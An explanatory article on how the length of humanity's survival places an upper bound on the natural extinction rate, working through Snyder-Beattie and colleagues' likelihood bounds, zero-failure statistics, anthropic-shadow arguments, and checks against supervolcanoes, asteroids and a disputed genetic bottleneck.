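# How humanity's survival limits natural extinction risk, and why AI has no comparable base rate

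## How a survival record limits the extinction rate

Natural extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out from causes that earlier humans also faced, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. It excludes anthropogenic risk, which human activity creates, for example through nuclear weapons or advanced AI. Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers cannot estimate its extinction rate by counting past cases.

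In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, the Oxford researchers Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined. They concluded that this risk was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They wanted the number partly for comparison, since the lower the natural risk is, the larger anthropogenic risk is relative to it.

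### Why not add up the hazards?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the method of adding up the extinction risks from individual natural hazards, because the estimate for each hazard is so uncertain and the list may have gaps. Each estimate depends on how often the hazard strikes and how likely it is to kill everyone. Astronomers know fairly well how often a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth, but as Ord said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, it is much less clear what would happen to humanity afterwards.

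The list of known natural risks may have gaps, since scientists identified some of them only recently. They confirmed in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and did not work out until 1980 that an impact could cause a mass extinction. They discovered gamma-ray bursts, which come from exploding or colliding stars, through satellites the United States had launched to look for Soviet nuclear tests. Ord sees no particular sign that such discoveries are slowing.

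The length of time humanity has survived can set an upper limit on the natural extinction rate, because our ancestors were exposed to undiscovered hazards as well as known ones. A sum over the known hazards can't set this limit, because it leaves out an unknown amount of risk.

### From years survived to a ceiling

If the risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of *Homo sapiens* surviving for 2,000 centuries, about as long as it has existed, would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. Either humanity has been extremely lucky or the risk is lower than 1% per century.

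To make this general, write μ for the extinction rate, the chance per year that the species dies out, and t for the survival record, the number of years it has lasted so far. If μ stays constant, the species gets through one year with probability 1 − μ and through t years in a row with probability (1 − μ)^t. For small μ this is almost exactly

P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend the assumption of a constant extinction rate with studies of many groups of organisms, in which a constant risk fits the pattern of survival well.

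In our case t is the known quantity and μ the unknown one, so the formula works in reverse. For each candidate μ, it gives the probability of a survival record as long as ours. The authors divide this by the same probability under a very low reference rate, 10⁻⁸ a year, or one extinction in 100 million years. The result is the relative likelihood, L. Under the reference rate, a species survives 200,000 years with probability 0.998, so the division changes next to nothing and L is very nearly e^(−μt). Pick a value of L too small to take seriously, solve for μ, and the upper bound is

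μ = −ln(L) / t

For L = 0.1, −ln(L) is 2.30. Dividing by 200,000 years gives an upper bound of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ (rounded to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the paper), which is a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.12% per century (1 in 870). For L = 10⁻⁶, −ln(L) is 13.8 and the bound is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.69% per century (1 in 145).

Ord's book *The Precipice* gives different numbers. According to *Summary of The Precipice*, Ord is extremely confident that natural risk is below 0.34% per century, and his best guess is that it is below 0.05%. The same formula gives both numbers with different cut-offs. Setting L = 0.001 gives 0.34%. The 0.05% figure is one extinction per 2,000 centuries, and at that rate humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving as long as it has.

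The cut-off has little effect on the bound. Lowering L from 0.1 to 10⁻⁶ makes the test 100,000 times stricter but raises the bound only sixfold. The length of the record matters more, since doubling t halves the bound.

### When did the record begin?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated the bound for four starting points. The table adds a fifth, 233,000 years ago, based on a later dating of the Ethiopian fossils they used for their shortest record.

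| Survival record (years) | Starting point | Bound at L = 0.1 | Bound at L = 0.01 | Bound at L = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 233,000 | The same fossils, 2022 dating | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 315,000 | Fossil from Morocco | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 588,000 | Split from the Neanderthals | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
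| 2,000,000 | Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Ethiopian fossils come from Omo-Kibish, and in 2019 their accepted age was about 195,000 years. Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022) revised it in *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, using a layer of volcanic ash above the bones. The ash was too fine to date directly, so they matched its chemistry to an eruption of the Shala volcano, 350 kilometres away, and dated crystals from the thick deposits there at 233,000 years, give or take 22,000. Since the ash fell after the bones were in the ground, this is a minimum age, and there is no firm maximum yet. A record of 233,000 years tightens the bounds on the extinction rate to about 1 in 101,000 a year at L = 0.1 and 1 in 17,000 at L = 10⁻⁶. The gain is modest, but even the low end of the error range, 211,000 years, is longer than the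 record that the 2019 paper used.

The Moroccan fossil is older but more open to argument, because its braincase may be more primitive. The date in the Neanderthal row could also change. Hominides' *La nouvelle étude du crâne Yunxian 2 repousse les origines d'Homo sapiens* (2025) covers a study of a Chinese skull suggesting that *Homo sapiens* may have begun to emerge more than a million years ago. Starting the record at one million years would lower the L = 0.1 bound to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶.

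Two million years seems a low estimate for the age of the genus *Homo*. IFLScience's *Oldest Ever Homo Erectus Fossils Dating To 2 Million Years Old* (2026) dates one species, *Homo erectus*, to two million years ago, and Hominides' *Une mandibule d'Éthiopie qui raconte l'apparition du genre Homo* (2014) describes a jaw from Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia that may extend the genus back to 2.8 million years ago.

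### Can the genus stand in for the species?

The genus row gives by far the most reassuring number, 1 in 870,000 a year, but it also needs the most care because several branches of *Homo* died out. At least one of several branches survived for two million years, which is more likely than the survival of one branch picked in advance.

At an extinction rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, a single species has a 1% chance of lasting two million years. In a hypothetical genus of ten species that face separate dangers at that rate, the chance that at least one lasts that long is nearly 10%. If the genus row is used to limit the rate for a single species, it would therefore understate the likelihood of this rate by a factor of almost ten.

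This objection is weak for dangers that threaten every branch at once. An impact that darkened the whole planet would endanger every kind of human, so the number of branches hardly matters and the full two million years count toward the survival record. The objection still applies to local causes, such as a drought or a stronger competitor, which can wipe out one species without harming related ones.

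The extinctions of other species provide a check on the genus bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median lifespan for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate is constant, those medians imply about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ per year, not far below the genus bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Our ancestors probably caused some of those extinctions, and some species may have evolved into new ones without dying out, so the natural rate could be lower still. The genus bound is therefore reasonable for worldwide catastrophes, but the record of *Homo sapiens* alone is the safer choice for natural causes of every kind.

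### What "almost guaranteed" means

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call it "almost guaranteed" that the yearly risk is below 1 in 14,000, and "likely" that it is below 1 in 87,000. If the risk were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. These relative likelihoods are not the probabilities that the true rate is above each bound. Calculating those probabilities also requires a prior, meaning a view of how probable each rate was before looking at the survival record.

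Suppose that only two rates are possible, the reference rate of 10⁻⁸ and a high rate of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, for which L = 0.1. Someone who starts out thinking them equally probable ends up giving the high rate a probability of

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09

Someone who starts out 90% sure of the high rate ends up 47% sure, so the rate is far from refuted. If the high rate is instead 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, the same person's confidence drops from 90% to about 1 in 110,000. The choice of words is therefore fair, because the stricter bound holds under almost any reasonable prior, while the looser test behind the 1 in 87,000 figure is still open to dispute.

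The misreading is correct under one prior, which gives equal weight to every rate from zero upwards. The probability that the true rate exceeds the bound is then exactly L. But this prior is a strange starting point, because it heavily favours high rates.

Statisticians have met this difficulty in medicine. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. Priors meant to express no opinion gave 95% upper limits on the risk ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on experience with the older agent gave a limit of 0.11%.

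### Bounds and estimates

Engineers and doctors often have to judge the risk of something that has not happened yet. The best-known formula for this is the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial is about 3/n. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, give the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests. The upper bound on the risk is then about 3% per patient. Drug regulators also use the rule for side effects that never appeared in drug trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

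The rule is the same calculation as the extinction bound with L = 0.05, because −ln(0.05) is about 2.996, which rounds to 3. If each year is a trial, 200,000 years without extinction give an upper bound of 3/200,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

Other formulas are meant to give a best estimate. Dividing the number of failures by the number of trials, n, gives zero when there have been no failures, which is implausible. Bailey (1997), in *Estimation from Zero-Failure Data*, examined a method from explosives testing. As Razzaghi (2002) explains in *On the Estimation of Binomial Success Probability With Zero Occurrence in Sample*, this method finds the failure rate at which a record with no failures would have had a 50% chance of occurring. Razzaghi also gives a Bayesian estimate, 1/(2(n + 1)). Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, argued that three standard methods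 are too pessimistic and then derived the approximation 2/(5n), which Quigley and colleagues prefer. Work on global catastrophes has also used 1/(3n).

All of these amount to some constant divided by n, so they can go on one scale.

| Formula | Yearly rate for n = 200,000 | Chance of a 200,000-year record at that rate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8/n (L = 10⁻⁶) | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in a million | Bound |
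| 3/n (rule of three) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% | Bound |
| 2.3/n (L = 0.1) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% | Bound |
| 0.69/n (Bailey) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% | Estimate |
| 1/(2(n + 1)) (Razzaghi) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 61% | Estimate |
| 2/(5n) (Quigley and colleagues) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 67% | Estimate |
| 1/(3n) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 72% | Estimate |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 40 but are consistent, because one is a rate that humanity's survival makes very hard to believe and the other is a guess at the actual rate.

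Confusing an upper bound with a best estimate can do harm. Smith, who co-wrote the contrast-agent paper, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious bound made the danger look smaller. Treating 1 in 14,000 as an estimate of natural risk is a similar mistake when comparing it with human-made risks, because it overstates the natural risk.

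### If the rate has changed over time

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also allow the extinction rate to vary over time. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−Θt), where Θ is the average rate over the whole period, and the bounds apply to Θ exactly as they did to μ. Because they limit only the average, applying them to the present requires assuming that natural risks are no higher now than they were on average in the past. The survival record is weak evidence for that assumption. If a new danger had appeared 100 years ago and carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year since, far above even the strictest bound, it would have lowered our chance of surviving the full 200,000 years by only about 10%.

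## Whether our own existence biases the record

Some researchers think humanity's survival record is biased because only a species that has survived can look back over one. This would be an observation selection effect, a bias that can arise when people could have gathered the data only in histories where they survived. In the worst case, humanity would see 200,000 years of past survival whatever the extinction rate had been, so the record could not support any upper bounds on that rate.

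### Why survival might be poor evidence

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised the objection while assessing fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. One fear was vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop into a more stable state and the destruction would spread at the speed of light. The fact that life has survived here for nearly 4 billion years does not by itself show that such events are rare, because nobody can live in a region that one has already destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that even if vacuum decay typically struck every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a place that had escaped so far.

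They therefore used evidence that this effect could not distort, the date when the Earth formed. If sterilising events are frequent, few regions of space stay intact for long, and most observers will live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They estimated how many habitable planets formed at each date and multiplied this by the chance of a region surviving until then, which falls exponentially. If sterilising events came more often than once every 2.5 billion years on average, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. At one every 1.1 billion years, the share drops to 0.1%, which gives their main upper bound of about one sterilising event per billion years, at 99.9% confidence. The time that observers take to evolve does not affect the result, because the risk during that time reduces the number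 of early and late planets by the same proportion.

This rate is far below any bound from the human survival record, but it covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet. It excludes a catastrophe that killed every human but left bacteria alive, so the method cannot replace the survival record.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. The anthropic shadow is the set of catastrophes we could not find in our past because they would have prevented our existence. Researchers estimate these risks from past frequencies, but no researcher's history can include the deadliest cases, so the paper concludes that the estimates are systematically too low. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), gives the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs as an example. Only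 a narrow range of impact sizes would have led to humans, so humans were bound to find an impact of roughly that size at that point in their past.

### How far the bounds could move

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this effect could distort their own result. They use the word observerhood for the stage at which a species can measure and analyse its survival record. Let S be the time a species takes to reach that stage and T the time at which it dies out. The adjusted likelihood is the probability of a record longer than t among only those lineages that become observers before they die out:

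L*(μ) = P(T > t, given that T > S)

The result depends on how S behaves, so they tried four models. In the first, observerhood arrives in a single step at a constant rate, as it would if language came from one chance mutation. In the second, the rate of that step rises as populations grow. In the third, observerhood requires several steps in sequence, such as tools, culture and writing. In the fourth, it takes a fixed number of years.

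With a single step at a constant rate θ, the adjusted likelihood works out as

L*(μ) = e^(−μt) × [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))]

If observerhood comes quickly, θ is large, the bracket is close to 1 and the original formula returns. If observerhood is extremely slow, 1 − e^(−θt) is almost exactly θt, θ cancels, and

L*(μ) = (1 + μt)e^(−μt)

This is the largest correction the model allows, even if observers would normally take 20 billion years to appear. For a rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, it raises the likelihood from about 1 in a million to about 15 in a million. Because the likelihood falls exponentially as the rate rises, a slightly higher rate cancels this increase, and the strict bound rises only to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵.

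| Expected time to observerhood | θ (per year) | Bound at L = 0.1 | Bound at L = 0.01 | Bound at L = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short (no correction) | Very large | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20,000 years | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 200,000 years | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No upper limit | Approaching 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

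In the paper's version of this table, the bounds in the middle rows match waits of 20,000 and 200,000 years, except that one bound is printed as 7.3 where the formula gives 7.4. But the paper labels those rows θ = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, which correspond to waits of 5,000 and 50,000 years. The error is harmless, because the printed values of θ would have made the corrections smaller.

The correction stays small because, when the extinction rate is high, lineages that survive long enough to become observers must do so early, after 1/(θ + μ) years on average. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and observerhood after a million. Nearly every lineage would die out first, and the few that became observers would do so after about 1,000 years. Their scientists would find a record of survival far shorter than our 200,000 years.

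If lethal events arrive at rate μ, the original likelihood, e^(−μt), is the chance of no such event in t years, and the corrected one, (1 + μt)e^(−μt), is the chance of at most one. If observerhood needs three slow steps, the formula becomes the chance of at most three, and the bounds rise to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ at L = 0.1 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ at L = 10⁻⁶. A single step whose chance of having happened grows with the cube of time gives the same bounds. More steps, or a steeper rise, would loosen them further. The paper's reply is that such models make early observers implausibly rare. For a 200,000-year record to be typical at a rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, the chance would have to grow with the 14th power of time. Of the lineages that became observers, fewer than one in a trillion would then do so within 10,000 years.

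### If observerhood takes a fixed time

The fixed-time model takes this to the extreme and breaks the bound. If every lineage needs exactly τ years to produce observers, then all observers have at least τ years behind them, and the adjusted likelihood depends only on what came after:

L*(μ) = e^(−μ(t − τ))

If τ is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record are informative. The bound at L = 0.1 then rises to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or about 1 in 2,200, which is 40 times the bound from the full record.

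Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because biological and cultural change always involves some chance. At an extinction rate of 10⁻⁴ per year, a lineage survives 200,000 years with probability e^(−20), about 1 in 485 million (the paper prints 1 in 200 million). Anyone who thinks humanity was that lucky has to explain why it didn't develop science early instead, which would have been a much easier kind of luck. At the same rate, a lineage has a 37% chance of surviving its first 10,000 years, so early observers would outnumber late ones unless the odds against developing science in that time were worse than about 180 million to one.

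The paper's evidence that the timing could have varied comes from archaeology. Symbolic art and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. Making art requires far less knowledge than dating fossils, so these finds cannot show that science might have arrived within 10,000 years. But even a little flexibility in the timing restores most of the evidence from our long survival. Suppose observers had a 1% chance of arising after 100,000 years and otherwise took 200,000. At an annual extinction rate of 10⁻⁴, only about 1 in 220 lineages with observers would then have a record as long as ours.

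### Thomas's case against any correction

Thomas (2024) argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the record needs no correction, even if the fixed-time model is true. Thomas reasoned that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and that whether we could have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself.

If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is not evidence about the diet, because of survivorship bias. If the researcher had instead picked ten people on the diet in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. The data look the same in both cases, so how much we can learn from humanity's record of survival depends on which case it resembles.

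Thomas answers it with a series of imaginary cases. In Supervolcano, an eruption has an unknown chance P of occurring before each generation on Earth, and each eruption has a known chance of ending life. Jack, who lives many generations in, finds that eruptions occurred before a fraction f of the generations and that none ended life. Thomas claims Jack should conclude that P is close to f, just as if the eruptions were heads in a long run of coin tosses.

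In Barking Dog, the coin-toss version, Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its chance of landing heads. Each time it lands heads, his dog might bark, but the dog never does. The silence would suggest few heads if Jacob had not been watching. But he has counted the heads, and for a given number of heads, the chance of silence doesn't depend on the coin's bias, so he can ignore the silence.

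In The Martians, Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her existence, and studies the Earth's history. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she can estimate P as Jacob would. Jack has the same geological record and knows the same facts about both planets. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on eruptions, so he can trust the record if she can.

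The step from Jacob to Jill is more disputable. A fatal eruption, unlike a normal coin toss, changes how many people ever live. On some theories, knowing which person you are is evidence about how many people there are, which would affect Jill's estimate as well as Jack's. Thomas holds that people should match their expectations to known chances in both cases, but admits that this is open to controversy.

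### Where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong

Ćirković and colleagues illustrated the anthropic shadow with an example in which an eruption has a 1/2 chance of occurring in each period and humanity has a 1/10 chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors would then find eruptions in only about 1/11 of past periods, so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency they observe. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but does not accept that someone who observes a frequency of 1/11 should multiply it by 5.5 to estimate the true chance.

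For example, suppose Jack's record covers 11 periods with one eruption, and compare a true chance of 1/2 per period with one of 1/11. Among histories with survivors, a single eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1/2. The anthropic shadow argument relies on this effect. But survival through all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Together, these favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

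Thomas finds the same omission in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Their adjusted likelihood takes it as given that humanity reached observerhood before dying out, but that is itself strong evidence of a low extinction rate. In the fixed-time model, a lineage reaches observerhood with probability e^(−μτ). Restoring this factor gives

e^(−μτ) × e^(−μ(t − τ)) = e^(−μt)

and τ disappears. With τ at 195,000 years and μ at 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of lasting to observerhood is about 1.4 in a million and the chance of lasting the remaining 5,000 years is 0.71, so the product is back at one in a million.

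The other models need one more correction, because their adjusted likelihood also counts lineages that become observers only after t years, and we know that humanity became observers within that time. Including this fact multiplies e^(−μt) by the probability that a lineage becomes observers within t years. That probability does not depend on μ, so it does not affect the comparison between rates, and the original bounds hold in all four models. The same reasoning strengthens Tegmark and Bostrom's result, raising the lower bound on the average time between sterilising events from 2.5 billion to 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence.

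### Can a shadow survive?

One way to resist Thomas's argument is to treat our existence as certain under every hypothesis, and so never as evidence for any of them. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) tests this view with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and a player picks one at random and survives a shot. If survival is not evidence about which gun the player picked, the player has no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. Yet players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000.

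Will Howard raised a subtler version of the worry while discussing Thomas's paper in the comments on a forum post by Rose (2024) with the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In a game where drawing a red ball means extinction, every surviving player has seen only green balls, so even those with dangerous jars will think their jars are safe. Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Most survivors have safe jars, and ordinary updating gave them the best strategy.

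Researchers on the origin of life have a similar dispute. The physicist Brandon Carter held that we can learn almost nothing from our existence about how easily life begins, and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes the reply that this misuses old evidence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) gives the example of a coin that has already landed heads three times. Anyone who assigned those tosses a probability of 1 because they had already happened could never learn whether the coin was fair. Carter's intuition is still common. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) states that we can't meaningfully deduce from life's survival on Earth how probable that survival was, but a few lines later it infers from the same history that life is resilient.

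A better defence of the shadow starts from the possibility that many planets are inhabited. If enough are, some will have observers with long records even if the extinction rate is high. Whether this matters depends on how people should reason about being one observer among many. Under the self-sampling assumption, they reason as if they were a random member of some class of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, they also treat worlds with more observers as more probable.

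In the simplest case, with a single planet, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions agree. Trammell, commenting on Rose's post, imagined a world that lasts at most two periods, with one observer in each. The risk of extinction between the periods is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both are equally probable at the start. For an observer in the second period, the probability that the risk is 1/2 falls from 0.5 to 0.36 under either assumption. Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, found the same agreement in an example about surviving the Cold War. The two assumptions can disagree if the world might last longer. When Trammell allowed a third period, the probability of the higher risk for an observer in the second period fell to 0.40 under the self-sampling assumption and 0.36 under the self-indication assumption.

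Lukas Finnveden went back to two periods and added a second planet with the same risk. The self-indication assumption still gives 0.36, but the self-sampling assumption gives 0.39, and would give 0.41 with a very large number of planets. Survival therefore still counts as evidence under the self-sampling assumption, but for slightly less. Trammell attributed the disagreement in both cases to the doomsday argument, which says that we are unlikely to be among the earliest of all observers and should therefore expect fewer to come after us. That argument makes the high risk look more probable even before survival is taken into account.

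The full shadow, in which the probability stays at 0.5, requires both many planets and a class of observers that contains only those in the second period. For humanity, the class would have to be something like all observers who live 200,000 years after their species emerged. Crisford points out that it is unclear what the same moment would mean for aliens, since it could be counted from the formation of their planet, the origin of life or the beginning of language. Taylor objects that people who use such a class would ignore the dangers they had already survived but learn from surviving new ones.

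Recent work on the choice of reference class also counts against this defence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice does not affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, and that a class that is too small gives wrong answers. They discuss life in the universe rather than the anthropic shadow, but their rule applies directly. The question here is how many lineages last as long as ours, and a class limited to those that did leaves out the shorter-lived lineages needed for comparison. Anyone who still prefers the narrow class would have to estimate natural risk from evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as the extinction rates of other mammals.

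## Which natural risks the bound covers

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds against mammal extinction rates, how long other hominin species lasted, and how often natural disasters and mass extinctions occur. Survivorship bias is less of a worry with this evidence because it depends much less on our own survival. For example, palaeontologists can study a species whether or not it died out.

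The table compares each rate with three of the bounds. The natural extinction rate is almost certainly below 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year and likely below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The third bound, 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, comes from the record of the whole genus *Homo*.

| Evidence | Yearly rate | Tightest bound above this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal extinctions, highest estimate | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mammal extinctions, lowest estimate | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
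| Hominin extinctions | 0.7 to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Eruptions over 1,000 km³, 2018 estimate | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Eruptions over 1,000 km³, 2004 estimate | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Asteroids at least 1 km wide | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Asteroids at least 5 km wide | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flood basalts (vast, long-lasting lava flows) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Supernovae | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
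| Gamma-ray bursts | 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mass extinctions | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

### Other species

Estimates for mammals range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The lowest comes from family trees based on DNA, a method some have criticized, and the highest from fossils. Even the highest is about a sixth of the 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ bound.

A rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year is slightly above the genus bound, so it doesn't support that bound. It doesn't refute it either, because a lineage would still have a 2.7% chance of lasting two million years at that rate. Humans may also be safer than a typical mammal, since we have a wide range, a large population and a varied diet, though large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk.

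How long hominin species typically lasted implies extinction rates just below the genus bound. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, so our 200,000 years are not unusual for the genus.

Palaeontologists have counted 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, and five of them were major. The true number is probably higher, because the count relies mostly on sea animals with durable skeletons and almost certainly leaves out crises that mainly affected species that fossilise poorly (Mani, Erwin and Johnson, 2023, *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*). But for the rate to reach even the genus bound, researchers would have to have missed more than 30 mass extinctions for each one they found. The more important limitation is that most species die out between mass extinctions, so this check covers only worldwide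 catastrophes.

### How often a disaster strikes and how often it kills everyone

A disaster's frequency is the highest extinction rate it could cause, and it would reach that rate only if every occurrence killed everyone. This matters most for supervolcanoes. By the 2018 estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years, or 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year. That is just below the loosest bound of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it is above it. It is about five times the 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ bound.

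Humanity has clearly survived eruptions of this size. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) lists four in the past 100,000 years, in Indonesia, New Zealand, Japan and Guatemala. If all such eruptions were fatal, humanity would have had about a 1 in 130,000 chance of lasting 200,000 years. If they come every 17,000 years, the 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ bound limits the chance that a given eruption causes extinction to about 20%, and the genus bound limits it to about 2%.

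The Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, was the most severe of the past two million years. Later evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption almost wiped out humanity, as some researchers had argued it did. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and some climate records from Africa contain no sign of a severe volcanic winter. Baum contrasts an early model, in which the globe cooled by 8 to 17°C, with a later one in which the parts of Africa where humans lived cooled by less than 4°C.

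Those climate records are averages over decades, so they could miss a short disaster followed by a quick recovery. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the evidence from other apes more conclusive. If humans had survived Toba only by luck, related species should have suffered badly too. But most great apes had no population crash around that time, with eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans as possible exceptions. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that volcanologists remain sceptical that any single eruption could cause human extinction.

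The same distinction applies to asteroids. An asteroid at least 1 km wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or every 700,000 years in the NASA figures that Mani and colleagues use. Both rates are above the genus bound, but an impact of that size may not even cause a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years.

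### Did our ancestors almost die out?

Genetic evidence points to a more dramatic possible near miss. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people. They concluded that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years.

Their method, FitCoal, uses the site frequency spectrum, which records how many genetic variants appear in one of the sampled genomes, how many in two, and so on. Growing and shrinking populations leave different patterns in this spectrum. But it omits most of the information in the genomes, and different population histories can produce almost the same spectrum.

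Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, used this weakness to test the claim. Using another program, mushi, they found that a history with only a mild decline produces almost the same spectrum as the reported crash. They then simulated data from the mild history and checked whether three methods could recover it. Relate and MSMC2 came close, but FitCoal inferred a sharp bottleneck that was not there, even though it was given the exact spectrum. Deng and colleagues also found it odd that the crash appeared in African populations but not in others, since the two groups shared their ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

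The original team has defended its result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi with the average of ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the average in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi was off by about two orders of magnitude. The team also found no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which would remove the oddity.

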